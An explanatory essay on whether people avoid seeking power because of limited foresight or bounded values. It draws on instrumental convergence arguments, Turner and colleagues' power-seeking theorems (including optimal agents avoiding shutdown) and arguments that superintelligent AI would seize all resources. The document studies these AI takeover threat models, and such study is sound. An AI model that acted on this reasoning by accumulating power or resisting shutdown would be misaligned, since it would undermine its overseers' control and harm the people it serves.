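# Whether human restraint comes from limited foresight rather than bounded values

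## The two explanations and how to tell them apart

Most people never try to become powerful. They hold a job, raise children, perhaps sit on a committee, and leave companies and countries to the few who want to run them. This seems odd at first, because power would help with almost any aim, such as curing a disease or saving the local football club. Power here means the ability to bring about what one wants across many situations, whether through money, office, allies, force or knowledge.

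Restraint here means not seeking power that would help with one's goals, whatever the reason. According to the foresight hypothesis, people show restraint mainly because they do not see the strategies that would bring them power, or cannot carry them out. The rival explanation is that their values are bounded, so that either modest means fully satisfy their goals or they object to what getting power would involve. The two explanations differ on what happens when people get better at planning. If poor foresight was holding them back, they should seek more power, but if their values were, they could become excellent planners without seeking more.

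### Why power should attract almost everyone

Nearly everyone with an income has reason to file a tax return, because trouble with the tax office gets in the way of most other plans. Filing is an instrumental goal, something most people want only for the sake of something else, and people with very different lives converge on it. The example comes from *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), a philosophical paper about what very intelligent machines would do. Its instrumental convergence thesis generalizes this observation. Bostrom argues that achieving certain things "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across a great variety of goals and circumstances, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His candidates are staying alive, keeping one's goals intact, thinking better, having better technology and acquiring resources.

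All of these add to an agent's power, and the reason power is useful is simple enough. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, suggests thinking of it as a stock of options: the more options an agent has, the likelier it is that one of them leads somewhere the agent prefers. Alexander Turner and colleagues have proved theorems along these lines. The idea has its soft spots. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is a convergent goal but doubts how much it helps with prediction, since there is not always a fact about which of two options brings more power. (Does a judge have more of it than a millionaire?)

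Bostrom remarks that, other things equal, a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise what would be instrumentally useful, where intelligence means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. This leads almost directly to the foresight hypothesis, that people who leave power alone may not be intelligent enough, in this sense, to see what it would do for them. Bostrom does not draw that conclusion about people. He notes that they usually gather resources far beyond their biological needs, partly for comfort and largely for status, mates, friends and influence. He also notes that agents competing with others of similar ability may find that the drawbacks of acquiring more outweigh the benefits.

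Still, many readers see few people around them trying to conquer others, and Carlsmith presents their objection fairly. They argue that humans care about survival, food and shelter, but beyond that associate the pursuit of power with greed or unusual ambition, and that many people who plan well show little of either. He cites Steven Pinker, who offers women as proof that an advanced intelligence need not turn into a conquistador, and Maciej Cegłowski, who gives his roommate as a counterexample. Byrnes (2025), in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, describes the disagreement between theorists who expect ruthless machines and people who point out that humans are not like that, and rejects the explanation that humans are just not smart enough.

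### A cheque and a bank

Carlsmith answers that the objection considers people in only one set of circumstances. Whether somebody seeks power depends on a combination of their abilities, desires and circumstances. Most adults have roughly the abilities of their neighbours. Laws and social pressure constrain them, their time is limited, and many of the ways to gain power would break moral rules that they care about in their own right. In different circumstances, they would behave differently. It makes little sense for most people to spend their lives trying to found a billion-dollar company, because the returns to the effort are too low, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. He concludes that almost everyone will seek some kinds of power in some circumstances, especially when it is easy to get and keep, and that this is compatible with instrumental convergence.

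The cheque is a thought experiment, but the answer is hard to doubt. It rules out the idea that ordinary people have no use for a billion dollars. They would like the money but are unwilling to do what it usually takes to get it.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues that Bostrom's statement of the instrumental convergence thesis combines two claims. The first, which Thorstad calls Goal Realization, is that certain things would raise the chances of reaching a wide range of goals. The second, Goal Pursuit, is that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. He credits the distinction in part to J. Dmitri Gallow, whose draft paper *Instrumental Convergence?* examines the thesis using decision theory. Thorstad thinks the second claim does not follow from the first, because it is agents who act, not goals, and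 an agent has many goals at once and will not sacrifice all the others to one.

Thorstad uses himself as an example. Money would help with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He admits to bending such scruples now and then, but that is different from abandoning them for a great gain. He adds that nearly everyone, himself included, pursues money sometimes, far fewer people pursue great power at serious expense to others, and almost nobody seeks total and permanent control over humanity. That is partly because they expect to fail, but also, he says, because most normal humans find the prospect of world domination "rather unappealing".

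One philosopher's report about himself is weak evidence about humanity, and Thorstad gives no data for the claim about most normal humans. But the bank example is enough to show that pursuit does not logically follow from usefulness, because one person who sees the use of something, could have it, and leaves it alone is a counterexample.

Carlsmith's and Thorstad's examples vary different things, so they are not rival answers to whether people are power-seekers at heart. The company and the cheque offer the same prize by honest means, but the company takes decades of work at long odds and the cheque takes a minute's walk. The bank robbery carries little risk, because Thorstad stipulates that he would escape, but the means are dishonest. World domination changes the prize itself. A person can consistently cross the street for the cheque, refuse to rob the bank and have no wish to rule the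 world, and most readers of both papers are probably like this.

Carlsmith has since moved some way towards this view. In a 2025 essay, he writes that his earlier work left instrumental convergence "too amorphous". An agent may have some reason to seek power and stronger reasons not to, so one has to look at everything it wants and every option it has. He gives the example of an employee who is wondering whether to hack into her company's payment system. She thinks she has about a 50% chance of success, which would bring her about $10 million but force her to abandon her life and go on the run. Her choice depends on four attitudes: how content she is to carry on as she is (satisfaction), how much she wants the money on those terms (ambition), how much she minds the lying and stealing involved (inhibition), and how much she dreads being caught (failure aversion).

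Carlsmith gives no formula, but an earlier version of the framework, his 2024 post *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, assumes that the agent reasons roughly by expected value, and on that assumption the pieces fit together. Write $p$ for her chance of success, and $A$, $I$, $F$ and $S$ for ambition, inhibition, failure aversion and satisfaction. She goes ahead if

$$p(A - I) - (1 - p)F > S.$$

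Some invented numbers illustrate this. Suppose her present life is worth 10 to her, the money 100, and a failed attempt minus 60. At even odds she steals if her inhibition is below 20, so a fairly mild dislike of stealing is enough to stop her. If she is sure to get away with it, the failure term drops out, and it takes an inhibition of 90 to stop her. Thorstad describes this second situation when he says he would not rob the bank even with a safe escape. He is claiming that his objection to the means is strong enough to stop him even when there is no risk of being caught.

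With the cheque, $p$ is close to 1 and $I$ is close to zero, so almost any liking for money is enough. Founding the company is just as honest, but $p$ is tiny. If a failed founder ends up at zero on the same scale, she needs a better than one in ten chance of success to make it worth trying, and few people have anything like that.

### Four things that could hold one person back

That inequality has no term for foresight. It ranks options that a person has already thought of and could carry out. Failures of foresight and execution come before this ranking, and considering a single person helps to separate them from everything else.

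Ruth, a hypothetical bus driver, wants the river through her town to be clean enough to swim in. A dye works upstream pollutes it. The district council decides what the works may discharge, so a council seat, money or a block of loyal voters would help her a good deal. She writes the council one letter a year and does nothing else about the river.

Perhaps she lacks *foresight*, the ability to notice a strategy and predict where it leads. She may never have connected a council seat with the river. Or she may know that the council issues the permits but not see how a newcomer with no party could get from a first leaflet to a majority on the right committee. Her planning horizon, or how far ahead she considers consequences, may also end next summer, when the permit isn't up for renewal for six years.

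Or she may see all this but fail at *execution*, which means carrying out a strategy over the time it takes. She resolves to knock on doors every evening and gives up in the second week. Carlsmith compares this to deciding to go to the gym every day and then not going.

Ruth may instead lack *opportunity*, meaning what her circumstances permit given rivals, laws and resources. One party may have held the seat for forty years, or the council may own the buses and the law may bar council employees from standing. Even a flawless planner in her position would stay at home.

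*Bounded values* explain restraint when a person sees the strategy, could carry it out, has the opportunity, and still does not want to. Ruth's goal may be satiable, meaning that it can be fully met, after which more resources add little or nothing. She wants to swim in this river and has no plans for any other, so once the water is clean, a second term on the council does nothing for her. Or she may have a side constraint, an objection to certain means that holds even when they would work. For example, she might know something shameful about the owner of the dye works but refuse to use it for blackmail, even though that would get the river cleaned up by autumn.

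People often confuse two things with bounded values. One is a competing attachment. In the 2024 post, Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to spend the week with family and to make a single paperclip. World domination would let this person check and recheck the paperclip, but it would take a month away from home, so the person stays home. Ruth may likewise prefer evenings with her grandchildren to committee meetings. That preference limits what she would give up for power, and she might well take a seat that left her evenings free.

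A satiable end restrains an agent from seeking power only when doing so has some drawback, though for human beings it nearly always does. Bostrom has a footnote about an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep acquiring resources to recount the paperclips, as long as this had no drawback. A side constraint applies whether or not there is a drawback.

### The counterfactual test

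We can separate these by changing one and holding the others fixed. Suppose Ruth's values stay the same, and so do her town, her rivals, the laws and her bank balance. Then suppose only her foresight improves, as if a well-informed friend had gone through every route to a clean river with her and explained how each was likely to end. Or suppose only her execution improves, so that she keeps to her resolutions for months. In each case, we check whether she now seeks more power than she did before.

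Carlsmith draws the distinction behind this test in a footnote about plans that an agent never considers. The agent would have rejected some of these plans and adopted others. You may never have thought of embezzling from your employer, but you would have dismissed the idea immediately if you had. Carlsmith's example of a plan the agent would have adopted involves a sociopath who feels no guilt but hasn't noticed that robbing his elderly neighbour would pay very well. The honest employee and the sociopath look the same from outside, and neither has thought about crime. But only the sociopath is making a mistake by his own standards, and he would become dangerous if someone pointed it out.

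If the foresight hypothesis is right, most restrained people are like the sociopath in this one respect, though the plans they overlook are mostly legal and dull. Ruth would stand for election once she saw how to get onto the council, and would eventually consider county office once she saw that the county has a say in what the council can do. Each time her planning improved, she should seek more power, at least until she ran out of opportunities.

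If bounded values are what restrain her, her behaviour may change a great deal while her appetite for power hardly changes. She writes better letters and sends them to the right official. She might even take the council seat, if the river needs it, and give it up afterwards. It makes no difference how many uglier options her friend lists. Thorstad gives numbers that fit this case, although he uses them to argue against arguments that count up possible values. He rates helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at minus 100. If blackmailing her at minus 150 and murdering her at minus 500 are added, he still helps her across the street. Better foresight adds options, but they don't change the choice of someone who rates them all below what they were already going to do.

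A test should therefore measure how far the pursuit of power rises and where it stops. If Ruth goes as far as the council and no further, that would be evidence for both explanations, because poor foresight was keeping her from the seat and a goal that can be satisfied keeps her from wanting more.

The most serious way to misread the result is to take "no change" as proof of bounded values. If the seat is unwinnable and Ruth has good foresight, she will realise this and stay at home, exactly as she would if she did not want the seat. To tell these cases apart, we also have to make the seat easy to get by honest means, as in Carlsmith's cheque example. If Ruth turns down a council seat that she could have just by signing her name, then the odds were not what kept her at home.

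Better foresight can also reduce the pursuit of power. Some people who now pursue it would stop if they could foresee the lawsuits and the ruined marriage as well as the office. The foresight hypothesis implies that better foresight would increase the pursuit of power on balance across many people, so a few people changing in either direction would not settle whether it is true.

What people fail to notice may also depend on what they value. Carlsmith's 2021 report discusses why people rarely consider murder as a way of getting what they want. One suggestion is that their upbringing has trained them not to think of it. Carlsmith adds that murder doesn't serve most people's objectives, because they hate the idea and would get into trouble, so it makes sense for them not to spend time thinking about it. In the later essay, he relays Owen Cotton-Barratt's suggestion that an agent might in some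 sense be trying not to think of a plan because it would choose the plan if it did. For these reasons, even an honest statement that "it never crossed my mind" is poor evidence for the foresight hypothesis.

By this test, the cheque and bank examples settle less than they first appear to. Both give the person all the foresight they need, since a billion-dollar cheque is obviously worth collecting and crossing a street takes no perseverance. Moving from the company to the cheque removes three obstacles at once, the long odds, the need to find a strategy and the need to stick to it for decades, so Carlsmith's example cannot show which of them was stopping people. The bank example is better evidence, because Thorstad stipulates perfect foresight and a clear opportunity and still refuses, as bounded values predict. But it covers only crimes. People could gain much of the power they pass up by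 respectable means, such as saving, standing for office or spending years collecting allies, and a scruple against robbery does not explain why so few of them try. The foresight hypothesis is most plausible for these slow, honest routes.

Observation alone cannot show why Ruth writes her yearly letter but does not seek a council seat. She would look the same whether she had overlooked the council, lacked the stamina for it, could never win, or did not want to sit on it. Two of these may well hold her back at once, in which case removing one will appear to change nothing. Comparing her with people who did seek power is also difficult, because a successful politician probably differs from her in ambition and opportunity as well as foresight. People's mistakes may offer a clue. They often misjudge their chances, and if a sober estimate of the odds were all that restrained them, overconfident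 people would make hopeless bids for power in large numbers. Some do, as lists of fringe candidates show, but most never stand for anything. This suggests that the odds are not the whole explanation, though it does not show whether they failed to think of seeking power or did not want it.

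## Why a longer view gives a modest goal a use for power

Ruth wants the river to be clean and to stay clean. Every year brings a new chance that the dye works will find a friendlier council and start dumping again. The further ahead she looks, the more of those years she has to consider, and the more use she has for lasting control over the permits. A goal that can be fully met can therefore limit the pursuit of power over a short period but give a reason for it over a long one.

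### Hobbes and Rousseau on looking ahead

Thomas Hobbes (1651), in the *Leviathan* chapter *Of the Difference of Manners*, ascribes to all mankind a restless desire for "power after power, that ceaseth only in death". He says this desire sometimes comes from a hope for greater pleasures or an inability to be content with moderate power, but people also seek more power because without it they cannot be sure of keeping the means to live well that they already have. Even kings, who have the most power, spend their efforts on protecting it, with laws at home and wars abroad.

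In the same chapter, Hobbes writes that everyone tries to get a contented life and to secure it, and that people differ only in how they go about it. They differ partly in their passions and partly in their knowledge, or opinions, of what causes what. These two differences are close to the two explanations of restraint, bounded values and limited foresight.

In *Of Religion*, the next chapter, Hobbes compares the man who "looks too far before him" to Prometheus, whose liver grew back each night after an eagle ate it by day. The far-sighted man worries all day about death, poverty and other calamities, and gets relief only in sleep. Animals, which have little or no foresight, enjoy food and ease as they come. Hobbes uses the comparison to explain religion, not ambition. He argues that people who cannot find the causes of their fortunes imagine invisible powers behind them. But the comparison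 is consistent with the previous chapter, because someone who sees dangers a long way off has more to protect himself against.

How much protection he needs depends on his neighbours. The next chapter, *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind, as Concerning Their Felicity, and Misery*, describes life without any government. Some people there enjoy conquest and carry it further than their safety requires. Others would be "glad to be at ease within modest bounds", but they would not last long if they only defended themselves, so they have to expand as well. Their modest goal requires conquest only because nobody else protects them. Where there is a government, Hobbes expects the love of ease to make people obey it. He points out that his readers still lock their doors and chests at night, although they have laws and officers to protect them. But a lock gives them very little power, and many people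 seek little more than that.

A century later, Rousseau, in *A Dissertation On the Origin and Foundation of The Inequality of Mankind* (1754), complained that philosophers who wrote about natural man had really described man in society. His own natural man eats under the first oak, drinks from the first brook and sleeps beneath the tree that fed him. His few wants are easily met and he knows of little that could make him want more, so he has neither foresight nor curiosity, and his plans "hardly extend to the close of day". Rousseau calls this hypothetical reasoning, not history. His one supposedly real example is of Caribbean people who sell their beds in the morning and come back in tears to buy them in the evening. It reads like colonial gossip and is not evidence about anyone's foresight.

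The disagreement between Hobbes and Rousseau matters for the counterfactual test, which has to hold a person's values fixed. In Hobbes's account of security, a man's goal of living well can stay the same while looking ahead shows him what it will take. Rousseau thinks that knowledge also changes what people want, since nobody can desire or fear a thing without some idea of it. His natural man has no plan for old age because he has never thought about it. If Rousseau is right, we cannot improve people's foresight without changing their values, and some of the extra pursuit of power would come from new wants rather than better plans for existing ones.

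Rousseau also describes a case in which foresight alone achieves nothing. He imagines that tools fell from the sky and people somehow learned to plan ahead and to farm. He argues that even then nobody would cultivate a field if the first passer-by could strip it. People would see the value of a harvest, but also that they were unlikely to keep it.

### A comfortable life over 5 years and over 40

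A hypothetical example can isolate the effect of the planning horizon. Daniel works for a small printing firm. He has a flat he likes, enough money and his Sundays free, and all he wants is to keep this life. Each year he has a 2% chance of losing it for good, perhaps because the firm closes. He could reduce that to 0.5% by acquiring some power: saving hard, buying into the firm and making allies in the town. This would take up a lot of Sundays, a sacrifice he rates at 0.2 on a scale where keeping his comfortable life to the end of his planning horizon is worth 1 and losing it is worth 0.

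If he looks $T$ years ahead, his chance of keeping that life is $0.98^T$ without power and $0.995^T$ with it. Power is worth its cost when

$$0.995^T - 0.98^T > 0.2.$$

| Years ahead | Chance without power | Chance with power | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.904 | 0.975 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.817 | 0.951 | 0.13 |
| 17 | 0.709 | 0.918 | 0.21 |
| 40 | 0.446 | 0.818 | 0.37 |

Over 5 years, Daniel would gain far less from power than he would give up to get it, so he is right to leave it alone. Over 40 years, he would easily gain more than he gave up. Power becomes worth seeking at about 17 years, even though he is no greedier and his job is no less secure. With a 2% risk each year, he is more likely than not to lose his job within 35 years.

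This example isolates the effect of foresight, since Daniel's goal, the dangers he faces and what he would give up for power all stay fixed while he looks further ahead. It shows that a longer view can lead a contented person to seek power. The numbers are invented, though, and the example does not establish that real people are in Daniel's position.

These numbers are also sensitive to the example's assumptions. The example gives Daniel no credit for 39 good years if he loses everything in the fortieth. If he cares instead about the share of his years that are comfortable, seeking power becomes worthwhile at a horizon of about 34 years rather than 17. The amount he gives up to seek power matters more. If it is 0.05, he should seek power as soon as he looks 4 years ahead. If it is 0.5, he never should, because the gain peaks at about 0.47, with a horizon of around 92 years, and then shrinks.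 It shrinks because even a 0.5% yearly risk of losing everything makes the loss nearly certain over a long enough period. Under the original assumptions, a Daniel who planned for 400 years would therefore not seek power.

Now suppose that he could get the same protection only by blackmailing the firm's owner, and that he objects to blackmail even when it would work. This side constraint rules out the option, so he refuses whether he looks 5 years ahead or 40. We could also model his objection as a finite penalty. The gain from blackmail is a difference between two probabilities, so it can never exceed 1, and with these risks it never exceeds 0.47. A penalty larger than that makes him refuse however far ahead he looks.

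But Daniel's objection to blackmail does not stop him from buying shares. If he can become just as secure by honest means, a longer view can still give him a reason to use them. How far ahead he looks stops mattering only if he objects to every way of gaining power, or to having it at all.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Daniel has one definite goal, but the wider claim that power helps with almost any goal needs some way of averaging over goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) provide one in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They use a standard model from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn by collecting rewards. In this model, an agent moves between a finite number of states by choosing actions, and a reward function, which represents the agent's goal, assigns a number to each state. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that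 collects as much reward as possible, so an agent that follows one never fails at foresight or execution.

The discount factor, $\gamma$, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the future counts. A reward $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value. With $\gamma$ at 0.5, a reward ten steps away counts for about a thousandth of its value, and with $\gamma$ at 0.99 it still counts for about nine tenths. Discounting works like Daniel's horizon, except that the future fades gradually and has no cut-off. If he discounts his comfortable years this way, and an endless supply of them is worth 1, power gains him 0.12 when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and 0.34 when it is 0.99. Power starts to be worthwhile when $\gamma$ is about 0.95, where the gain matches the 0.2 he gives up to get it.

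Turner and colleagues define the power that a state $s$ gives an agent as

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

$R$ is a reward function drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of possible goals, and $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest expected discounted reward that an agent with that goal can collect starting from $s$. The definition subtracts $R(s)$, the reward for the starting state, because the agent can't control where it starts. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step, which keeps it from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Roughly, a state gives an agent a lot of power if agents with many different goals could all do well from there.

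One of their examples shows how a restriction can reduce POWER only for a patient agent. Each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent in an inescapable dead end has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can pick either of two states and stay there has 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. If that agent can stay in only one of the two states, and has to come straight back whenever it visits the other, its POWER becomes $(2/3 + \gamma/2)/(1+\gamma)$. When $\gamma$ is near 0, this is still about 2/3, because an agent that cares only about its next step still has two states to choose from. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, it falls to 7/12, or about 0.58.

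Their main theorem covers a completely patient agent, one with $\gamma = 1$ that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future. The theorem compares sets of long-run outcomes, which are states where the agent could settle or cycles it could repeat for ever. Suppose one set contains a copy of another, with the states relabelled, and neither shares states with the remaining outcomes that could be best for some goal. Then, for most goals, the larger set is at least as likely as the smaller one to contain an optimal outcome.

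"Most" here means that if any goal's rewards are shuffled among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting goals favour the larger set as favour the smaller. Suppose an agent can end up in one of three places, one of which is being shut down, and the rewards are 3, 2 and 1. Two of the six ways to assign the rewards put the 3 on shutdown, so the other four favour staying on. Turner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player, the game ends in a single state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible futures. Most ways of scoring the game therefore make it optimal to avoid immediate death, even though most of them are nothing like the real scoring.

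Turner and colleagues also prove a result for every discount factor, including those of short-sighted agents. If one action opens up a relabelled copy of everything that another action does, and the agent has no other way into either region, then the action with more options tends to be optimal. Few environments are symmetrical enough to qualify. The theorem for completely patient agents covers many more, but it shows only where agents tend to end up, not how they get there. The paper includes a world in which seeking POWER is a detour for most goals. For very patient agents, Turner and colleagues prove that an action which brings strictly more POWER than another when $\gamma$ is 1 also does so when $\gamma$ is close enough to 1. They leave open whether taking that action is then optimal.

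Extrapolating from their results, Turner and colleagues conjecture that when $\gamma$ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents. No theorem proves this, and they add that they do not yet formally understand if, when or why seeking POWER takes power away from others. It does not have to, as Tarsney shows with an example of friends ordering a pizza. They are all so meek that they would accept whatever toppings any one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza without taking power from the others.

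Complete patience also makes the main theorem a poor guide to somebody like Daniel. When $\gamma$ is 1, a one-off loss stops mattering because it averages out to zero over an endless future, so the theorem cannot help him decide whether 0.2 is too much to lose. If he would be equally happy with every available outcome, he favours neither set, and the count gives no reason to expect him to seek power.

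### Shuffled goals and real ones

Thorstad objects that results like these are little help in predicting what any particular agent will do. He is criticizing the argument that AI systems will disempower humanity, but much of his criticism applies to people too.

He first argues that the theorems establish less than that argument needs. An agent that avoids shutdown, or puts itself in a better position to achieve its goals, has not yet harmed anyone. Whether it goes on to do so depends on its goals, which might be to save the whales or to drink green tea. He also cites Gallow's point that taking power away from others could leave an agent with fewer options, because it would have fewer agents to interact with.

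He then challenges the counting argument by replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which every state is one step from every other and none leads out. Each state is some harmless activity, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so by the same reasoning most agents should enter and never leave. If they would, Dreamland is an easy fix for the supposed threat. If they would not, because a sensible agent can see that its states are all much alike, then having more states need not mean having more choice.

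The second answer is surely right, and Thorstad is sympathetic to it. It also fits modest people well. Great wealth would let Daniel choose among thousands of holiday homes, but he does not want one, so they are all the same option to him. A longer view can only make him care about the few differences that affect whether he keeps what he has.

Thorstad adds that shuffled goals are "motivationally inert". If an agent values shutdown at 3 and nothing else at more than 2, it will shut itself down. Most shuffles of those values would have made it stay on, but it acts on the values it has. The shuffles matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them, and neither training nor upbringing produces values at random. Turner and colleagues partly agree, noting that some arrangements of rewards may be more likely in practice than others and that designers usually try to specify good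 ones.

This objection is close to decisive when applied to people. The theorems are most useful to someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals, and we know a good deal about what people want. Daniel's case still holds because it starts from one definite goal and involves no counting.

### Protection, prizes and absolute power

Tarsney also asks what agents with unknown goals would choose, but makes fewer assumptions about the world they live in. He describes a position by the lotteries it offers, where a lottery is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. In the simplest sense, one position gives more power than another if it offers every lottery the other does and some more. An agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. If the extra lotteries extend the range in every direction, as a general increase in money or energy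 might, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

Free information never removes a lottery from the agent's options, since the agent can always ignore what it learns. So the pursuit of knowledge also fits this account of power. Hobbes similarly wrote that anxiety about the future leads people to look into the causes of things, because knowing the causes helps them arrange the present to their advantage.

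Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, so it may be unclear which position is more powerful. Tarsney gives an example that works with three or more outcomes. Suppose there are ten. A *veto* lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. A *boost* lets the agent make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others, giving it a probability of 1/4 and the rest 1/12 each. Someone who would be happy with anything except one disaster prefers the veto, because the boost would leave a 1/12 chance of that disaster. But the boost is better for someone who cares only about one prize, since it gives him a 1/4 chance of getting it, compared with 1/9 under the veto. Tarsney uses this to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose.

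Daniel would take the veto. He is easy to please and has a few bad outcomes to fear, so looking further ahead gives him reasons to want savings, a long lease and a friend who is a lawyer, but not the sort of power that makes a long shot more likely. This complicates measuring restraint, because people with modest goals and long horizons may accumulate power in forms that don't look ambitious, such as a pension. An observer who counts only political candidates and company founders would miss them.

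The difference between the veto and the boost disappears for an agent with absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. That agent can rule out the disaster and guarantee the prize. No agent that maximises expected utility would prefer any other position, whatever its goals, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to be more predictive for agents who have a good chance of gaining such power. Even they might decline it if their prospects are already very good without it, or if seeking it would mean giving up too much.

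He contrasts this with a world much like the present human one, where even the most powerful individuals cannot hope for anything like absolute power, and where pursuing power usually carries great risks and rules out things like "a quiet, carefree, private life". In such a world, he concludes, knowing that power is useful may help us relatively little in predicting what agents will do. So a Daniel with perfect foresight and no scruples might still stop at his shares and his allies, because no further power within his reach is worth giving up more of his Sundays. But if power became easier to get, a longer view could make him want it.

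Tarsney briefly considers agents who are averse to seeking power in itself. He suggests that if we knew nothing about an agent's values, we should think this aversion and an attraction to seeking power equally likely, so agents might still tend to seek power on balance. That reasoning also depends on ignorance of the agent's values, and it gives no grounds for assuming that the two are equally common among people.

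### When the last bit of safety costs too much

AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* notes two exceptions to the idea that an agent which always maximises something will want to control everything. The agent may care only about the near future, or its goal may be easy to satiate. The second exception can depend on the first, as it did for Daniel, whose easily satisfied goal kept him away from power only while his horizon was short.

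Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a much stronger claim about superintelligent AI. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a single want that can never be satisfied is enough to give an agent a use for all the resources there are. A diver whose gear fails will fight to reach the surface, but people with enough oxygen stop thinking about it and don't stockpile canisters. Wealth, pleasant experiences and the admiration of others are harder to get enough of, so a person with both kinds of want is insatiable overall.

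They think that an agent without any such want could end up behaving the same way. It might never be certain that it had achieved its goal, and keep using resources to become slightly more confident. Or it might have something to defend until the end of time. Even an AI that wanted only to paint one car red could keep checking that the car was red, and build defences so that nobody could ever paint it blue.

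They are right that a satisfied goal nearly always leaves something to gain, but the gain also has to be worth its cost. Daniel's first purchase of security cut the yearly risk from 2% to 0.5%. Suppose a second, also at a cost of 0.2, would cut it by the same proportion, to 0.125%. Over 40 years, this raises his chance of keeping his comfortable life from 0.818 to 0.951. That gain of 0.13 is less than the cost of 0.2, so he should stop. Even a purchase that made him perfectly safe would gain him only 0.18.

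Looking further ahead justifies more purchases only very slowly. The second becomes worthwhile at about 65 years and a third at about 260, because each quartering of the risk, at the same price, needs a horizon roughly four times as long. Someone who plans for a working life has reason to buy once, and might buy twice if she also plans for her grandchildren. The oxygen example works in the same way. Many divers carry a spare supply. People at home would die without oxygen just as surely, but their supply is so unlikely to fail that canisters are not worth storing.

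Much the same is true of a single want that never runs out, because a want can be endless and still be weak. A man who would always like a little more applause might not give up one Sunday to get it. Yudkowsky and Soares ask readers to imagine easy ways to get much richer, or ways to improve the world that look cheap and fun. Accepting such an offer, like accepting Carlsmith's cheque, does not show what people would do if they had to make the usual sacrifices.

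If Daniel could gain power without giving anything up, he would be in the position of Bostrom's agent with its 32 paperclips, and the argument would apply to him as well. Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind an AI that could gather vast resources with very little effort, and they think laziness would not restrain it for long. In *Can we just make it lazy?*, another supplement to the book, they imagine a very lazy person who sees an easy way to create a much harder-working mind and hands over all his work to it. The closest most people can come to this is hiring somebody, which costs money, and an employee who is good at getting power for Daniel may also be good at taking it from him.

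All these calculations assume that power brings no new dangers. If other people retaliated, or if Daniel's shares and allies made him a more attractive target, his yearly risk might fall only to 1.2% instead of 0.5%. Over 40 years, even his first purchase would then not be worthwhile.

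## How far ahead people plan and how well they carry plans out

Daniel could work out whether to buy into the printing firm because he knew the odds for the next 40 years. Real people have to imagine those years. Psychologists have measured how well people plan, mostly with games in which a computer can find the best plan to compare with what people do. People often plan badly, especially in unfamiliar situations, which supports part of the foresight hypothesis. It is much less clear that bad planning is why they don't seek power.

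### Looking a few moves ahead

In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (2012), Huys, Eshel and colleagues studied what happens when a good plan includes a loss. Forty-six volunteers moved between six boxes on a screen by pressing one of two buttons. Every move won or lost a fixed sum, and they trained until they knew where each button led. They then had to make between two and eight moves and earn as much as possible. Eight moves allow 256 sequences, too many to check, so people have to ignore some.

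The volunteers tended to stop thinking ahead at a big loss, ignoring whatever lay behind it. The loss was 70, 100 or 140 pence, depending on the group, and the biggest gain was always 140. When the loss was 140, an equally good route always avoided it, so stopping there did no harm. When it was 70, the best route often went through the loss to a bigger gain. Huys and colleagues fitted models to the choices and found that people were about as likely to stop at a loss of 70 as at one of 140, even though stopping at 70 cost them money. For 40 of the 46 volunteers, the estimated chance of stopping was higher after a large loss than after any other result. A simple dislike of losing money did not explain this.

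Many ways of gaining power involve a loss of this kind along the way. Ruth's first campaign for the council will probably fail, but it may make her well enough known to win the next one. If she stops thinking ahead when she imagines the humiliating defeat, she won't consider the later win.

Volunteers in the experiment did readily accept a loss of 70 to reach the gain that followed when the problem had only three moves. They tended to avoid the same loss when it came deeper in a longer problem, where there was more to work out. Similarly, Ruth might happily pay for leaflets this month but overlook what she could do if she lost an election in two years.

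Practice makes people look further ahead, as van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues showed in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023). Players took turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, trying to get four in a row. The researchers fitted a model to each player's moves to estimate how many moves ahead the player was thinking, including the opponent's moves. Over five sessions, the estimate for 30 learners rose by about one move, from roughly five to six. They also gained 90 points on the Elo scale of playing strength, which corresponds to an expected score of about 63% against their former selves. The researchers attribute 36 of those 90 points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention. Planning depth also rose by nearly a move over 100 games among 1,000 people playing on a phone app.

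These depths may overstate how far ahead people plan, because the model often keeps searching after further search has stopped making a difference. A version that stops earlier gives lower numbers. Van Opheusden and colleagues add that people plan the later moves much more loosely than the first few. Deeper planning also does not always help. When 30 other players had 20 seconds for each move instead of 5, they planned further ahead but played no better, apparently because they overlooked more of what was on the board.

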